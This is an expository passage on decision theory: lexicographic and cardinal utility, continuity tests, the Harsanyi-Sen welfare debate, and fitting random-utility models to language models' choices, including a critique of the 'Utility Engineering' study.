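In the parcel example, the agent was indifferent between a parcel tomorrow and a mixture with a 0.8 chance of a parcel today, so 0.8 became the utility of a parcel tomorrow. Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that such a probability exists whenever one lottery ranks between two others. The forbidden-event agent has no such probability for $50. It prefers a certain $50 to any mixture of $100 and the forbidden event, however small the chance of the event. If the event has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, the utility of $50 would have to be at least 1. But the agent also prefers $100 to $50, so the utility of $50 would have to be below 1.

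Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms still maximises expected utility, but its utilities are lists of numbers rather than single numbers. The agent compares two lists by the first entry on which they differ. For the forbidden-event agent, m dollars has utility (0, m) and the event has utility (−1, 0). A 1% chance of the event and otherwise $50 has an expected utility of (−0.01, 49.5), which is worse than the (0, 0) of getting nothing for certain. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation, in which the positions in the list come from sorting the intervals between better and worse lotteries into classes.

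An agent's preferences determine these lists less precisely than they determine ordinary utilities. Besides changing the zero and the unit of each entry, we can add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one and still describe the same agent. For example, we can give the event a utility of (−1, 1,000,000) instead of (−1, 0). The agent considers money only when two lotteries have the same chance of the event, and the extra million then adds the same amount to both.

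### Lexicographic decision processes for AI agents

Researchers have used lists of this kind as rewards in reinforcement learning since at least 1998, when Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári published an early method. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) applies lexicographic priorities to bandit problems, in which an agent learns about its options by repeatedly choosing among them.

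Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman derive such rewards from axioms. They replace continuity with a condition called memorylessness: past events don't affect the agent's preferences about what comes next, except that some events end the run. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where r(e) is a list of rewards and the matrix Γ(e) does the work of a discount factor. Suppose an agent earns 10 now and then has a 90% chance of earning 20 more and a 10% chance of the forbidden event. Without discounting, the future has utility (−0.1, 18) and the whole run has (−0.1, 27). The 10 it has already earned adds only 9 because the event, if it happens, cancels earlier earnings too.

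Dropping continuity doesn't make agents much harder to analyse. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under a standard discounting assumption, a finite lexicographic process has an optimal policy that never randomises and is optimal from every starting state. Neither property is guaranteed in a constrained process, where the agent maximises reward subject to a limit on expected risk. Suppose the limit is 1%, one action earns 0 with no risk, and another earns 100 with a 2% risk. The best policy is to choose between them with a fair coin, which earns 50 on average with a 1% risk. The agent prefers this mixture to either action alone, which violates independence, so a tester could distinguish it from an expected-utility agent.

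Practical algorithms often relax the strict priority. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) handles the objectives in order of priority, each time keeping only the actions that come within a tolerance ε of the best. An agent that applied such a rule afresh to each pair of options could have cyclic preferences. Let ε be 0.001 and take three options:

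| Option | Chance of the event | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | $0 |
| B | 0.001 | $1 |
| C | 0.002 | $2 |

The agent would choose B over A and C over B, because in each pair the difference in risk is within the tolerance and the riskier option has the higher payoff. But it would choose A over C, because the difference in risk between them is too large. An observer can therefore distinguish this relaxed rule from the strict one.

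Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, set the tolerances to zero by default. Among the directions that don't, to a first approximation, worsen a higher-priority objective, each training step moves the policy in the one closest to the direction that most improves the lowest-priority objective. They object to extreme weights because a designer has to search for them and has no guarantee that the priorities will hold. This is compatible with the penalty argument. A large enough penalty exists for any finite set of options, but a designer can't calculate it without knowing the smallest difference in risk. *Lexicographic multi-objective linear programming using grossone methodology* avoids the search by calculating with infinitesimal weights.

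Some designs described as lexicographic use ordinary penalties. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five utility functions, for deference to humans, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and usefulness at its task. The agent maximises their weighted sum. One of the conditions on the weights is

α₄ × |c_min| > 2B × α₅,

where α₄ is the weight on low impact, α₅ is the weight on the task and B limits how large the task utility can be. This has the same form as K × 0.001 > 100, with |c_min| in place of the smallest difference in risk. If B = 10, |c_min| = 0.5 and α₅ = 1, weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions for the one-round case. The sum is a single real number, so this agent satisfies continuity.

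### What continuity tests measure

In an experiment presented as a test of continuity, the experimenter might offer the agent a choice between M and the mixture αL + (1−α)N for α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and check whether the agent switches once from M to the mixture. This tests monotonicity in probability rather than continuity. Monotonicity is the condition that if L ≻ N, a mixture with more L and less N is better.

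Monotonicity follows from independence. If α > β, the mixtures αL + (1−α)N and βL + (1−β)N both give L with probability at least β and N with probability at least 1−α. The remaining probability, α−β, goes to L in the first mixture and to N in the second. Since L ≻ N, independence requires the agent to prefer the first.

Suppose an agent reliably picks the mixture at α = 0.3, M at 0.4 and the mixture again at 0.5. If these are strict preferences, they violate monotonicity or transitivity. They don't violate continuity, which for these three lotteries requires only that the agent prefer one mixture to M and M to another mixture. The forbidden-event agent violates continuity but passes the test, because it switches exactly once, from M at every α below 1 to L at α = 1.

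*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which presents a machine-checked proof of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, explains continuity as the absence of sudden jumps. This reasonably describes how an agent values lotteries, but not how it chooses between them, because every expected-utility agent switches abruptly from M to the mixture once α passes the point of indifference. Another version of the axiom wouldn't improve the test, since *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) proves that several versions are equivalent for a class of complete and transitive preferences that includes all those satisfying independence.

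A switch does tell us something about the particular outcomes. If an agent accepts some gamble that risks N, then N is not infinitely bad for it compared with the other two outcomes, though another outcome still might be. (The section on tests of the axioms describes the continuity prompts that Tak and colleagues gave to language models.)

### Is an untestable axiom harmless?

The economist Itzhak Gilboa defends a related axiom, separability, by arguing that it has no empirical content and is just "a price we have to pay" for using a certain mathematical model. Separability, introduced in the first section, requires that some countable set of options separate every strict preference. *The Model Theory of Falsification* proves that adding it to any theory whose axioms quantify only over options, and not over sets of options, rules out no further observations. In outline, if a finite set of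 observations fits such a theory, it also fits a version with only countably many options, and the set of all those options is then the countable set that separability requires.

However, Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, shows that continuity can add testable content when the other axioms are weaker. His example concerns options with three numerical attributes. The question is whether an agent's preferences come from scoring each attribute separately and adding up the scores. Suppose we observe that

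- (−1, 0, 0) ~ (0, −1, 0)
- (1, −1, 0) ~ (−1, 1, 0)
- (1, 0, 0) ≻ (0, 1, 0).

If f and g are the scores on the first two attributes, the indifferences imply f(−1) + g(0) = f(0) + g(−1) and f(1) + g(−1) = f(−1) + g(1). Adding these equations and cancelling leaves f(1) + g(0) = f(0) + g(1), which contradicts the strict preference, so no additive scores fit.

Wakker's full record ranks all 27 combinations of −1, 0 and 1. It doesn't violate completeness, transitivity or coordinate independence, which says that changing a value two options share doesn't affect the preference between them. The record also can't refute continuity taken alone. But if at least three attributes matter, these four conditions together imply additive scores, which can't reproduce this ranking, so the record refutes the combination. An observer confident of the other three conditions could conclude that continuity fails.

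Continuity has this effect because it implies solvability, which says roughly that one can adjust an attribute until two options are exactly equally good. The adjusted options constrain the observed ones even if nobody ever offers them. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) quotes Köbberling and Wakker, who prefer to assume solvability explicitly because it is unclear what else continuity implies for finite data.

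This doesn't make continuity testable in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Independence over all lotteries already excludes every finite record that conflicts with expected utility, whereas coordinate independence leaves some conflicts for continuity to exclude. Wakker reports a parallel result by Gebhard Fuhrken and Marcel Richter, who made continuity purely technical for additive scores by assuming every cancellation condition of the kind used above. That requires an infinite list of axioms. So Gilboa's defence also works for continuity in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, but a tester who weakens independence has to check again whether continuity adds anything. (Leonard Savage's theory, which doesn't take probabilities as given, has structural axioms that raise similar questions, discussed in a later section.)

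Even when continuity rules out no finite record of choices, assuming it can affect predictions about new ones. The agent with a penalty of 150,000 would accept a one-in-a-million chance of the forbidden event for a dollar, and the lexicographic agent would not, although both fit the same test results. For a programmed agent, we can also read the code. If the program compares risks first and considers money only when the risks are equal, we know it will refuse the gamble at any risk it can distinguish from zero.

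Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a large enough penalty could match every choice such a program is able to make. Hibbard argues that finite sets are adequate for defining AI systems in a finite universe, and on that view a penalty could always replace a lexicographic rule. But we can see from the code that if someone increased the precision or raised the maximum payment to a million dollars, the lexicographic program would still put safety first, while an agent with a fixed penalty might start taking risks. A neural network may have no such rule to read, and a lexicographic training method is only indirect evidence of how the trained network makes decisions.

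## What lotteries reveal about the size of utility differences

An agent that satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms has a single utility number for every outcome. The agent's choices determine some features of these numbers, and the rest are chosen by convention. A utility function is ordinal if only its ranking of outcomes is meaningful, and cardinal if ratios of utility differences are meaningful too. Choices between lotteries reveal these ratios, as long as we represent the agent as maximising average utility. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether the ratios also measure how strongly the agent wants things, or how good the outcomes are for it.

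### Ratios of utility differences

Suppose A is the best outcome, C is the worst, and the agent is indifferent between B and the mixture pA + (1−p)C. The two options then have the same expected utility, so u(B) = p·u(A) + (1−p)·u(C). Rearranging gives

p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

The probability p is therefore the utility difference between B and C as a fraction of the difference between A and C. An experimenter can measure it to any practical precision. If the agent reliably takes the mixture when A has a 61% chance and reliably takes B when A has a 59% chance, p lies between 0.59 and 0.61.

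If we replace u with a + bu, the a drops out of both differences and the b cancels, so an agent's choices cannot determine the zero or the unit of the scale. We can therefore set both freely, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh trace to the freedom to pick numbers for the best and worst outcomes. In the parcel example, those numbers were 1 and 0.

Temperature scales work the same way. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The second number is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" means nothing on these scales. But on both scales, the rise from the first temperature to the third is twice the rise from the first to the second.

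### Testing the scale with a fourth outcome

With only three outcomes, any p between 0 and 1 fits some utility function, so measuring p tests nothing. A fourth outcome makes a test possible. Suppose the agent is indifferent between B and 0.6A + 0.4C, and also between D and 0.3A + 0.7C. Setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 gives u(B) = 0.6 and u(D) = 0.3.

All the utilities are now fixed, so the theory predicts how the agent will compare B with mixtures of A and D. The agent should be indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability q and D otherwise when 0.6 = q + 0.3(1−q), which gives q = 3/7, or about 0.43. The theory also predicts that the agent will be indifferent between D and a coin flip between B and C.

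The first prediction follows from independence and transitivity. Independence lets us replace D in the mixture (3/7)A + (4/7)D with 0.3A + 0.7C, the lottery that is as good as D. The result gives A with probability 3/7 + (4/7 × 0.3) = 0.6 and C otherwise, which is the lottery the agent found as good as B.

The rank-dependent agent from the section on independence, which gives a probability p the weight p², would fail this test. Suppose its first two answers are also 0.6 and 0.3. If its utilities run from 0 for C to 1 for A, then B is worth 0.6² = 0.36 to it and D is worth 0.3² = 0.09. It is indifferent between B and the mixture of A and D when 0.09 + 0.91q² = 0.36, so q is about 0.54 instead of 0.43. Measurement errors of up to 0.02 in each of the first two answers can't explain the gap, because expected utility would still require q to be between 0.38 and 0.47.

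Comparing D with mixtures of B and C would not show that this agent departs from expected utility, because it is indifferent when 0.36q² = 0.09, or q = 0.5, as expected utility also predicts. A tester should therefore check several sets of three outcomes. Ten outcomes that the agent ranks strictly give 120 such sets, each with its own indifference probability. Eight of those probabilities are enough to fix the utility scale, and the theory then predicts the other 112.

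Squaring the four utilities keeps A, B, D and C in the same order but changes every one of these probabilities:

| Indifference probability | Utilities 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0 | Squared: 1, 0.36, 0.09, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B against A and C | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| D against A and C | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| B against A and D | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| D against B and C | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An observer who saw the agent choose only between sure outcomes could not tell the two columns apart, but a single choice between B and an even chance of A or C would distinguish them.

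### Transformations that no choice can detect

Squaring each utility before taking the average changes the agent's behaviour, but squaring the average afterwards does not, because a larger non-negative number also has a larger square. More generally, any strictly increasing function of expected utility ranks all lotteries exactly as expected utility does. Take the exponential function, and define v(x) = e^u(x) for each outcome x. Then

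exp(Σ L(x)u(x)) = Π v(x)^L(x).

The right-hand side is a probability-weighted geometric mean, which raises each outcome's value to the power of that outcome's probability and multiplies the results. An agent that maximises the geometric mean of v therefore makes the same choice from any set of lotteries as one that maximises the expectation of u.

| What the agent maximises | B for certain | Even chance of A or C | Choice |
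| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation of u | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |
| Expectation of u² | 0.36 | 0.50 | the gamble |
| Square of the expectation of u | 0.36 | 0.25 | B |
| Geometric mean of e^u | 1.82 | 1.65 | B |

The step from C to B is 60% of the step from C to A if we measure it with u, but about 48% if we measure it with v. Both descriptions imply that the agent is indifferent between B and a 60% chance of A. The theorem's uniqueness clause doesn't exclude v, since it covers only functions whose *expected value* represents the preferences. So the additive form is a convenient choice of representation, but an agent's choices can't show that it is the right one.

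The philosopher Lyle Zynda made a similar argument about beliefs in 2000. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) gives an example in which each probability p below 1 becomes 1/(1−p) − 2, so 0 turns into −1, 0.5 into 0 and 0.75 into 2. These numbers break the laws of probability, but an agent with them could still make the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser by using a decision rule that compensates for the change. Zynda concluded that only the features common to all such representations are real. On his view, an agent can find one event more likely than another, but it makes no sense to ask how much more likely.

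Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much, because the size of such differences helps to explain behaviour. You would hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might take longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien. Similar evidence could bear on utilities. If an agent took longer over choices where the difference in u was small, and v predicted its hesitation less well, that would be a reason to describe the agent with u rather than v. But this evidence is about how the agent reaches its choices, and a record of the choices alone would not include it.

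They also argue that being representable as an expected-utility maximiser is different from being one. A bank machine can be represented as a human teller who never tires. In another example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. The theorem still assigns Holmes his old utilities, although they no longer describe what he wants. With a simple program, we could read the code to see whether it averages u or multiplies powers of v.

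One could avoid the problem by defining utility as whatever function the theorem delivers. Meacham and Weisberg object that this makes the concept much less interesting. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We can reconcile this with expected utility by supposing that they enjoy a good bargain. But if we always make such adjustments, "utility" becomes a name for whatever part of a person's preferences their beliefs don't explain.

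### Does this utility measure welfare?

Bernoulli evaluated gambles using a measure of benefit, and he assumed that people benefit less from an extra coin as they become richer. *Expected Utility: An Anniversary and a New Era* describes his theory and von Neumann and Morgenstern's as having the same mathematical form but radically different interpretations, because von Neumann and Morgenstern don't start from a measure of benefit.

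Suppose someone takes $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. One possible explanation is that the benefit of m dollars to her is √m, and she maximises her average benefit. The $40 is then worth about 6.3 and the gamble is worth 5. Another is that the benefit is m itself, but she is cautious about gambling with it, so she maximises the average of its square root. Under both explanations she maximises the expectation of √m, so we cannot tell which is correct from any choice she makes between monetary gambles.

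Several economists gave early warnings against ignoring this difference. In 1954 Daniel Ellsberg distinguished the older measurable utility, which concerned the intensity of satisfaction, from the new one, which concerned choices under risk. He saw no reason to expect the two to produce the same numbers. In 1958 William Baumol called the new measure "the cardinal utility which is ordinal" because its purpose was to predict how a person ranks lotteries. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves denied that their cardinal scale had normative significance. Leonard Savage also warned against confusing the new measure with the older idea of utility without risk.

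The economist John Harsanyi nevertheless used this kind of utility in an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being. His Aggregation Theorem considers a ranking of lotteries for each person, according to how good they are for that person, and another ranking according to how good they are overall. It makes three assumptions:

- Each person's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
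- The overall ranking satisfies them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking therefore maximises the expected sum of individual von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, given a suitable choice of scale for each person. Harsanyi's other result, the Impartial Observer Theorem, derives a similar sum from what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being any member of society.

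Amartya Sen objected that a sum of the utilities that represent people's rankings of lotteries need not be a sum of well-being. Suppose a person with well-being w has utility √w. Compare a policy that gives two people well-being levels of 16 and 0 with one that gives them 9 and 4. Total well-being is 16 under the first policy and 13 under the second, so a utilitarian prefers the first. The utilities sum to 4 and 5, so Harsanyi's formula (with the same scale for both people) favours the second. In this case the formula gives extra weight to the worse off, as in prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism.

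According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen accepted the mathematics of one theorem but denied that either theorem had to do with utilitarianism proper. They add that economists who disliked utilitarianism on principle tended to endorse this criticism without examining it further, and that those who worked with utilitarian models made little effort to answer it. John Weymark made the criticism better known in 1991 with *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, which described Harsanyi's results as axiomatising "weighted utilitarian" rules. The weights matter because each person's utility scale has its own arbitrary unit.

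The philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse later defended Harsanyi by appealing to measurement theory. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that they had identified a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it established Harsanyi's normative conclusion.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that the dispute is about what "well-being" means. A cubic parcel "twice as big" as another may or may not need a doorway twice as wide, depending on whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. Greaves suggests that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s. People could say which lives were better, but their usage didn't settle the ratios between differences in well-being. If so, Harsanyi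 was entitled to make the word precise by tying it to choices between lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had compared utility with temperature, which was only a ranking until thermometers gave it a more definite scale.

Sen thought we already have access to the sizes of welfare differences through introspection. Harsanyi may have thought that a quantity means nothing without a procedure for measuring it. Greaves rejects both positions. Requiring a separate measurement procedure would rule out "mass" in Newtonian physics, since nobody can define it without using other theoretical terms such as "force". Relying on introspection alone would let in questions with no content, such as whether the prime minister's house is "blorg", a made-up word. Feeling sure that such a question has an answer doesn't give it content.

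Her argument is weaker if there is another good way to measure well-being. Greaves knows of three proposals. One counts the smallest possible steps in happiness between two states, another uses a physical quantity such as the firing rate of certain neurons, and the third adds up separate scores for things such as health and education. Greaves doubts the assumptions behind these proposals, including the first two's assumption that well-being is happiness. If one of them worked, an observer could check whether its scale agreed with the one from lotteries. For example, if there were ten steps of happiness from C to A and B was four steps above C, B would be 0.4 of the way from C to A, whereas the lotteries put it at 0.6. Until one of the proposals works, calling von Neumann-Morgenstern utility "welfare" is a decision about how to use the word, which choices can't support or refute.

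### Four kinds of claim about AI agents

We can use these results to sort common claims about what an AI agent wants. A claim that depends on the zero, the unit or the additive form is partly about how we describe the agent. The table shows which changes to that description leave each claim true.

| Claim | New zero | New unit | New representation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It wants X twice as much as Y | no | yes | no |
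| It values its survival more than a person does | no | no | no |
| It is risk-averse in money | yes | yes | yes |
| It is indifferent between n of X and m of Y | yes | yes | yes |

**It wants X twice as much as Y.** This claim needs a baseline, because the ratio of two utilities depends on where zero is set. In the example with four outcomes, B has a utility of 0.6 and D has 0.3, so B's is twice D's. If we add 1 to every utility, the same agent has 1.6 for B and 1.3 for D, a difference of only 23%. With C as the baseline, the step from C to B is twice the step from C to D whatever the zero and unit, although with v in place of u the ratio would be about 2.35. In terms of choices, this means the agent is indifferent between D for certain and a coin flip between B and C, which a tester can check directly.

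Choices between lotteries can't show that an AI agent values its survival more than a person does, because the agent's and the person's utilities are on separate scales with no common unit. Suppose the agent would accept at most a 0.1% risk of permanent shutdown in return for some bonus, and the person would accept at most a 1% risk of death for the same bonus. If we set the value of the bonus at 1 unit for each of them, survival is worth 999 units to the agent and 99 to the person. But their choices fit equally well if we set the value of survival at 1 unit for each, in which case the agent values survival just as much as the person does and values the bonus about a tenth as much.

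We can still say that the agent accepts less risk for this bonus, which is often enough to predict its behaviour. To go further, we could ask an observer whether they would rather be the agent in one situation or the person in another, as some philosophers have proposed for comparisons between people. But the answers would reveal the observer's preferences. Sen made a similar point against Harsanyi, whose comparisons between people also went beyond what observed behaviour could confirm.

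**The agent is risk-averse in money.** An agent is risk-averse in money if it prefers the average payout of a gamble for certain to the gamble itself, such as $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. This definition compares lotteries directly, so it doesn't depend on how we write the agent's utilities. The shape of the utility function does, so it can mislead us. If we rank lotteries by the average of u(m) = √m, the graph of u flattens as m increases, as one would expect for a risk-averse agent. Ranking them by the geometric mean of v(m) = e^√m describes the same agent, but the graph of v gets steeper once m is above 1. Risk aversion also doesn't show whether the agent gets less benefit from each extra dollar or is cautious about gambling with benefits.

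Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models to choose between assets, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies). In one sample question, the choice is between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Every model was risk-averse, though to different degrees. To measure each model's risk aversion as a single number, they assumed a quadratic utility function. The estimate needs some such assumption because an expected return and a standard deviation don't fully specify a lottery, and a different function could give different numbers.

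They also found that moving an option to another position in the menu, or adding a third asset that was clearly worse, could change the strength of a model's preference between the same two assets, though its ranking of the assets was more stable. These strengths come from the model's internal scores or from how often it picks each option, a method the next section examines. The finding that the models are risk-averse in this task is therefore better supported than any figure for how risk-averse they are.

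**The agent is indifferent between n of X and m of Y.** This claim compares two sure outcomes, so it stays true even if u is replaced by u². But the agent may not trade X for Y at the same rate in other quantities. Suppose n apples have a utility of √n and m oranges have a utility of 2m. The agent is then indifferent between 4 apples and 1 orange, a rate of 4 to 1, and also between 16 apples and 2 oranges, a rate of 8 to 1. A published "exchange rate" between two goods therefore needs either a stated quantity or evidence that the rate is constant.

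## Utilities fitted to choice frequencies

The utilities in the previous section came from lotteries that the agent finds exactly as good as a sure outcome. Researchers who assign utilities to language models often instead ask a model the same question many times, count how often it picks each option, and treat a lopsided count as a sign of a large difference in utility. This method needs no lotteries, but the sizes of the fitted utility differences depend on an assumption about why the answers vary.

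### From frequencies to numbers

Let P(A, B) be the chance that an agent picks A when it can have A or B. A simple random utility model says that

P(A, B) = F(u(A) − u(B)),

where F is an increasing function and F(−d) = 1 − F(d), so options with equal utility each have a chance of one half. We can think of the agent as adding a random error to each utility whenever it chooses, then picking the higher total. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed normally distributed errors, which make F the normal distribution function Φ. The model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 uses the logistic function F(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d), so the odds of A over B are e^(u(A) − u(B)).

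Suppose a model picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Under logistic noise, the odds of each choice are 0.73/0.27 ≈ 2.7, so the odds of A over C are 2.7² ≈ 7.3, a chance of 0.88. Under normal noise, each utility difference is 0.61 and their sum is 1.23, which gives a chance of 0.89. A tester would have to ask about A and C roughly 4,000 times to tell these predictions apart, even knowing the first two frequencies exactly.

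The choice of F matters more for the size of utility differences. Suppose the model also picks D over E 95% of the time. The step from E to D is then 3.0 times the step from B to A under logistic noise, 2.7 times under normal noise, and 2.0 times if F is a straight line. Data can rule out some of these functions. The straight line predicts that the model picks A over C with frequency 0.96, which can be checked against its choices. But even with the right F, the fitted scale measures how reliably the agent picks one option over another, and it need not match the utility scale derived from the agent's choices between lotteries.

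If the agent always picks A over B, B over C and A over C, its choices give only a ranking, because utility differences of 10 and 1,000 fit them almost equally well. For a language model, how consistent the choices are depends partly on the sampling temperature. When a model answers with a single letter, halving the temperature squares the odds, so a probability of 0.73 becomes 0.88 and every utility difference in a logistic fit doubles. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the most likely letter, so its choices no longer show how large the utility differences are.

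### What these models rule out

Random utility models are testable because they restrict how the frequencies for different pairs fit together. Four restrictions are common:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are at least ½, so is P(A, C).
- Strong stochastic transitivity: in the same case, P(A, C) is at least as large as the larger of the other two.
- The Bradley-Terry product rule: P(A, B) × P(B, C) × P(C, A) = P(B, A) × P(C, B) × P(A, C).
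- The triangle inequality: P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

Every model of the form F(u(A) − u(B)) implies strong stochastic transitivity, because the utility difference between A and C is the sum of two nonnegative differences. The product rule holds only for logistic noise.

The triangle inequality comes from a different model, in which the agent follows a transitive ranking each time it chooses, but the ranking can change between choices. Any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C, so the probability of choosing A over C is at least P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1.

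| P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | Weak | Strong | Product rule | Triangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.60 | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | holds | fails | fails | fails |

The fourth row looks like a preference cycle, since the agent usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A. But an agent that switches between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB can produce a pattern like this although each ranking is transitive. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober made this point in 2011 about research on people. They re-examined data from more than 20 studies of intransitive choice and found that many of the datasets were consistent with mixtures of transitive rankings.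 (The section on tests of the axioms describes a transitivity study of language models' moral choices.)

### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025), the best-known use of these methods on AI systems. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, an asteroid devastating the Earth, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. Each question described two of these outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B".

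A revised version appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. In it, Mazeika and colleagues explain that they asked each question ten times in each order and combined the 20 answers into one frequency. They then fitted a Thurstone model in which every outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and its own amount of noise σ(x):

P(x, y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

A model of 500 outcomes has 1,000 numbers to fit. The data covered 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, and the procedure favoured pairs with close fitted utilities and outcomes it had rarely compared. The evaluation used randomly chosen pairs left out of the fitting.

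Giving each outcome its own noise level makes the model more flexible than the simple version above. It still implies weak stochastic transitivity, because the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time, but it no longer implies strong stochastic transitivity. For example, suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and noise standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. The model then predicts that A is chosen over B with probability 0.92 and B over C with probability 0.60, but A over C with probability only 0.69.

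Mazeika and colleagues used three main measures of coherence. The first, average confidence, is the share of answers that go to the more popular option in a pair. It was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for a simulated model that answers at random. The random model scores above 50% because 20 random answers rarely split evenly between two options. They call rising confidence a proxy for completeness, but forced choices can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, so average confidence measures only how decisive a model is.

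The second measure, the probability that a random trio of outcomes forms a cycle, fell below 1% for the largest models. On the base-10 scale of the paper's chart, the values for GPT-4o and the random model correspond to about 2.5% and 33%. Most trios drawn from such a varied list contain no close comparisons, so this test detects gross inconsistency better than it detects small local cycles.

The third measure is how often the fitted utilities predict the more popular option in the held-out pairs. GPT-4o's utilities did so 92.0% of the time, and the random model's 50.3%. This is good evidence that a single ranking summarises most of GPT-4o's answers, but it is not evidence for the numerical scale, because the prediction depends only on which option has the higher mean utility. The February version instead reported cross-entropy, which also penalises wrong probabilities, and found that it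 improved as models became more capable.

Both versions measure capability by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table gives the correlation of each result with MMLU accuracy.

| Measure | February 2025 | NeurIPS 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit of the utility model | −0.77 (error) | 0.76 (accuracy) |
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Cycles (logarithm of probability) | −0.79 | −0.79 |
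| Error on lotteries with stated probabilities | −0.91 | −0.87 |
| Error on lotteries without stated probabilities | −0.77 | −0.68 |
| Open-ended answers that match the top utility | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The first three rows are not independent evidence. A more decisive model has fewer near-even splits, where the majority is most likely to favor the lower-ranked option by chance. Greater decisiveness would therefore reduce cycles and improve predictions even if the underlying ranking stayed the same.

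Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple predictors that take a model's internal activations as input, to estimate the utility of each outcome. The probes' accuracy was near chance for a model with 1 billion parameters and approached that of the directly fitted utilities for larger models. So the larger models represent information that predicts their choices, although the probes might be detecting a general representation of good and bad news that also has other uses.

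### The treatment of order effects

Even strong models sometimes give the same letter whichever option comes first. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when they have to choose. They found that combining the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better.

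The better predictions justify combining the orders when the aim is to recover a ranking. They don't show that the model is indifferent, because a bias towards one letter can hide a real preference. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering "A" are 3 plus the utility difference in favour of the first option, and x is better than y by 1. The model picks x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% when x comes second. The average is 55%, whereas an unbiased model with the same utilities would pick x 73% of the time. Combining the frequencies therefore keeps the ranking but shrinks the estimated utility difference. Averaging the log-odds of picking x in the two orders, 4 and −2, would recover the true difference of 1.

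A fixed letter could also reflect a preferential gap. If GPT-4o gave the same letter for every amount from $2,000 to $5,000, its answers would be insensitive to sweetening, which exact indifference could not explain. Three amounts are too few to tell whether there is a gap.

Mazeika and colleagues also repeated the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, different wording and different labels, and in the middle of long programming tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated highly across these versions. Changing the temperature left correlations above 0.99. But correlations do not depend on a scale's zero or unit, so they could not have detected the stretching described above.

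### Lotteries and the noise model

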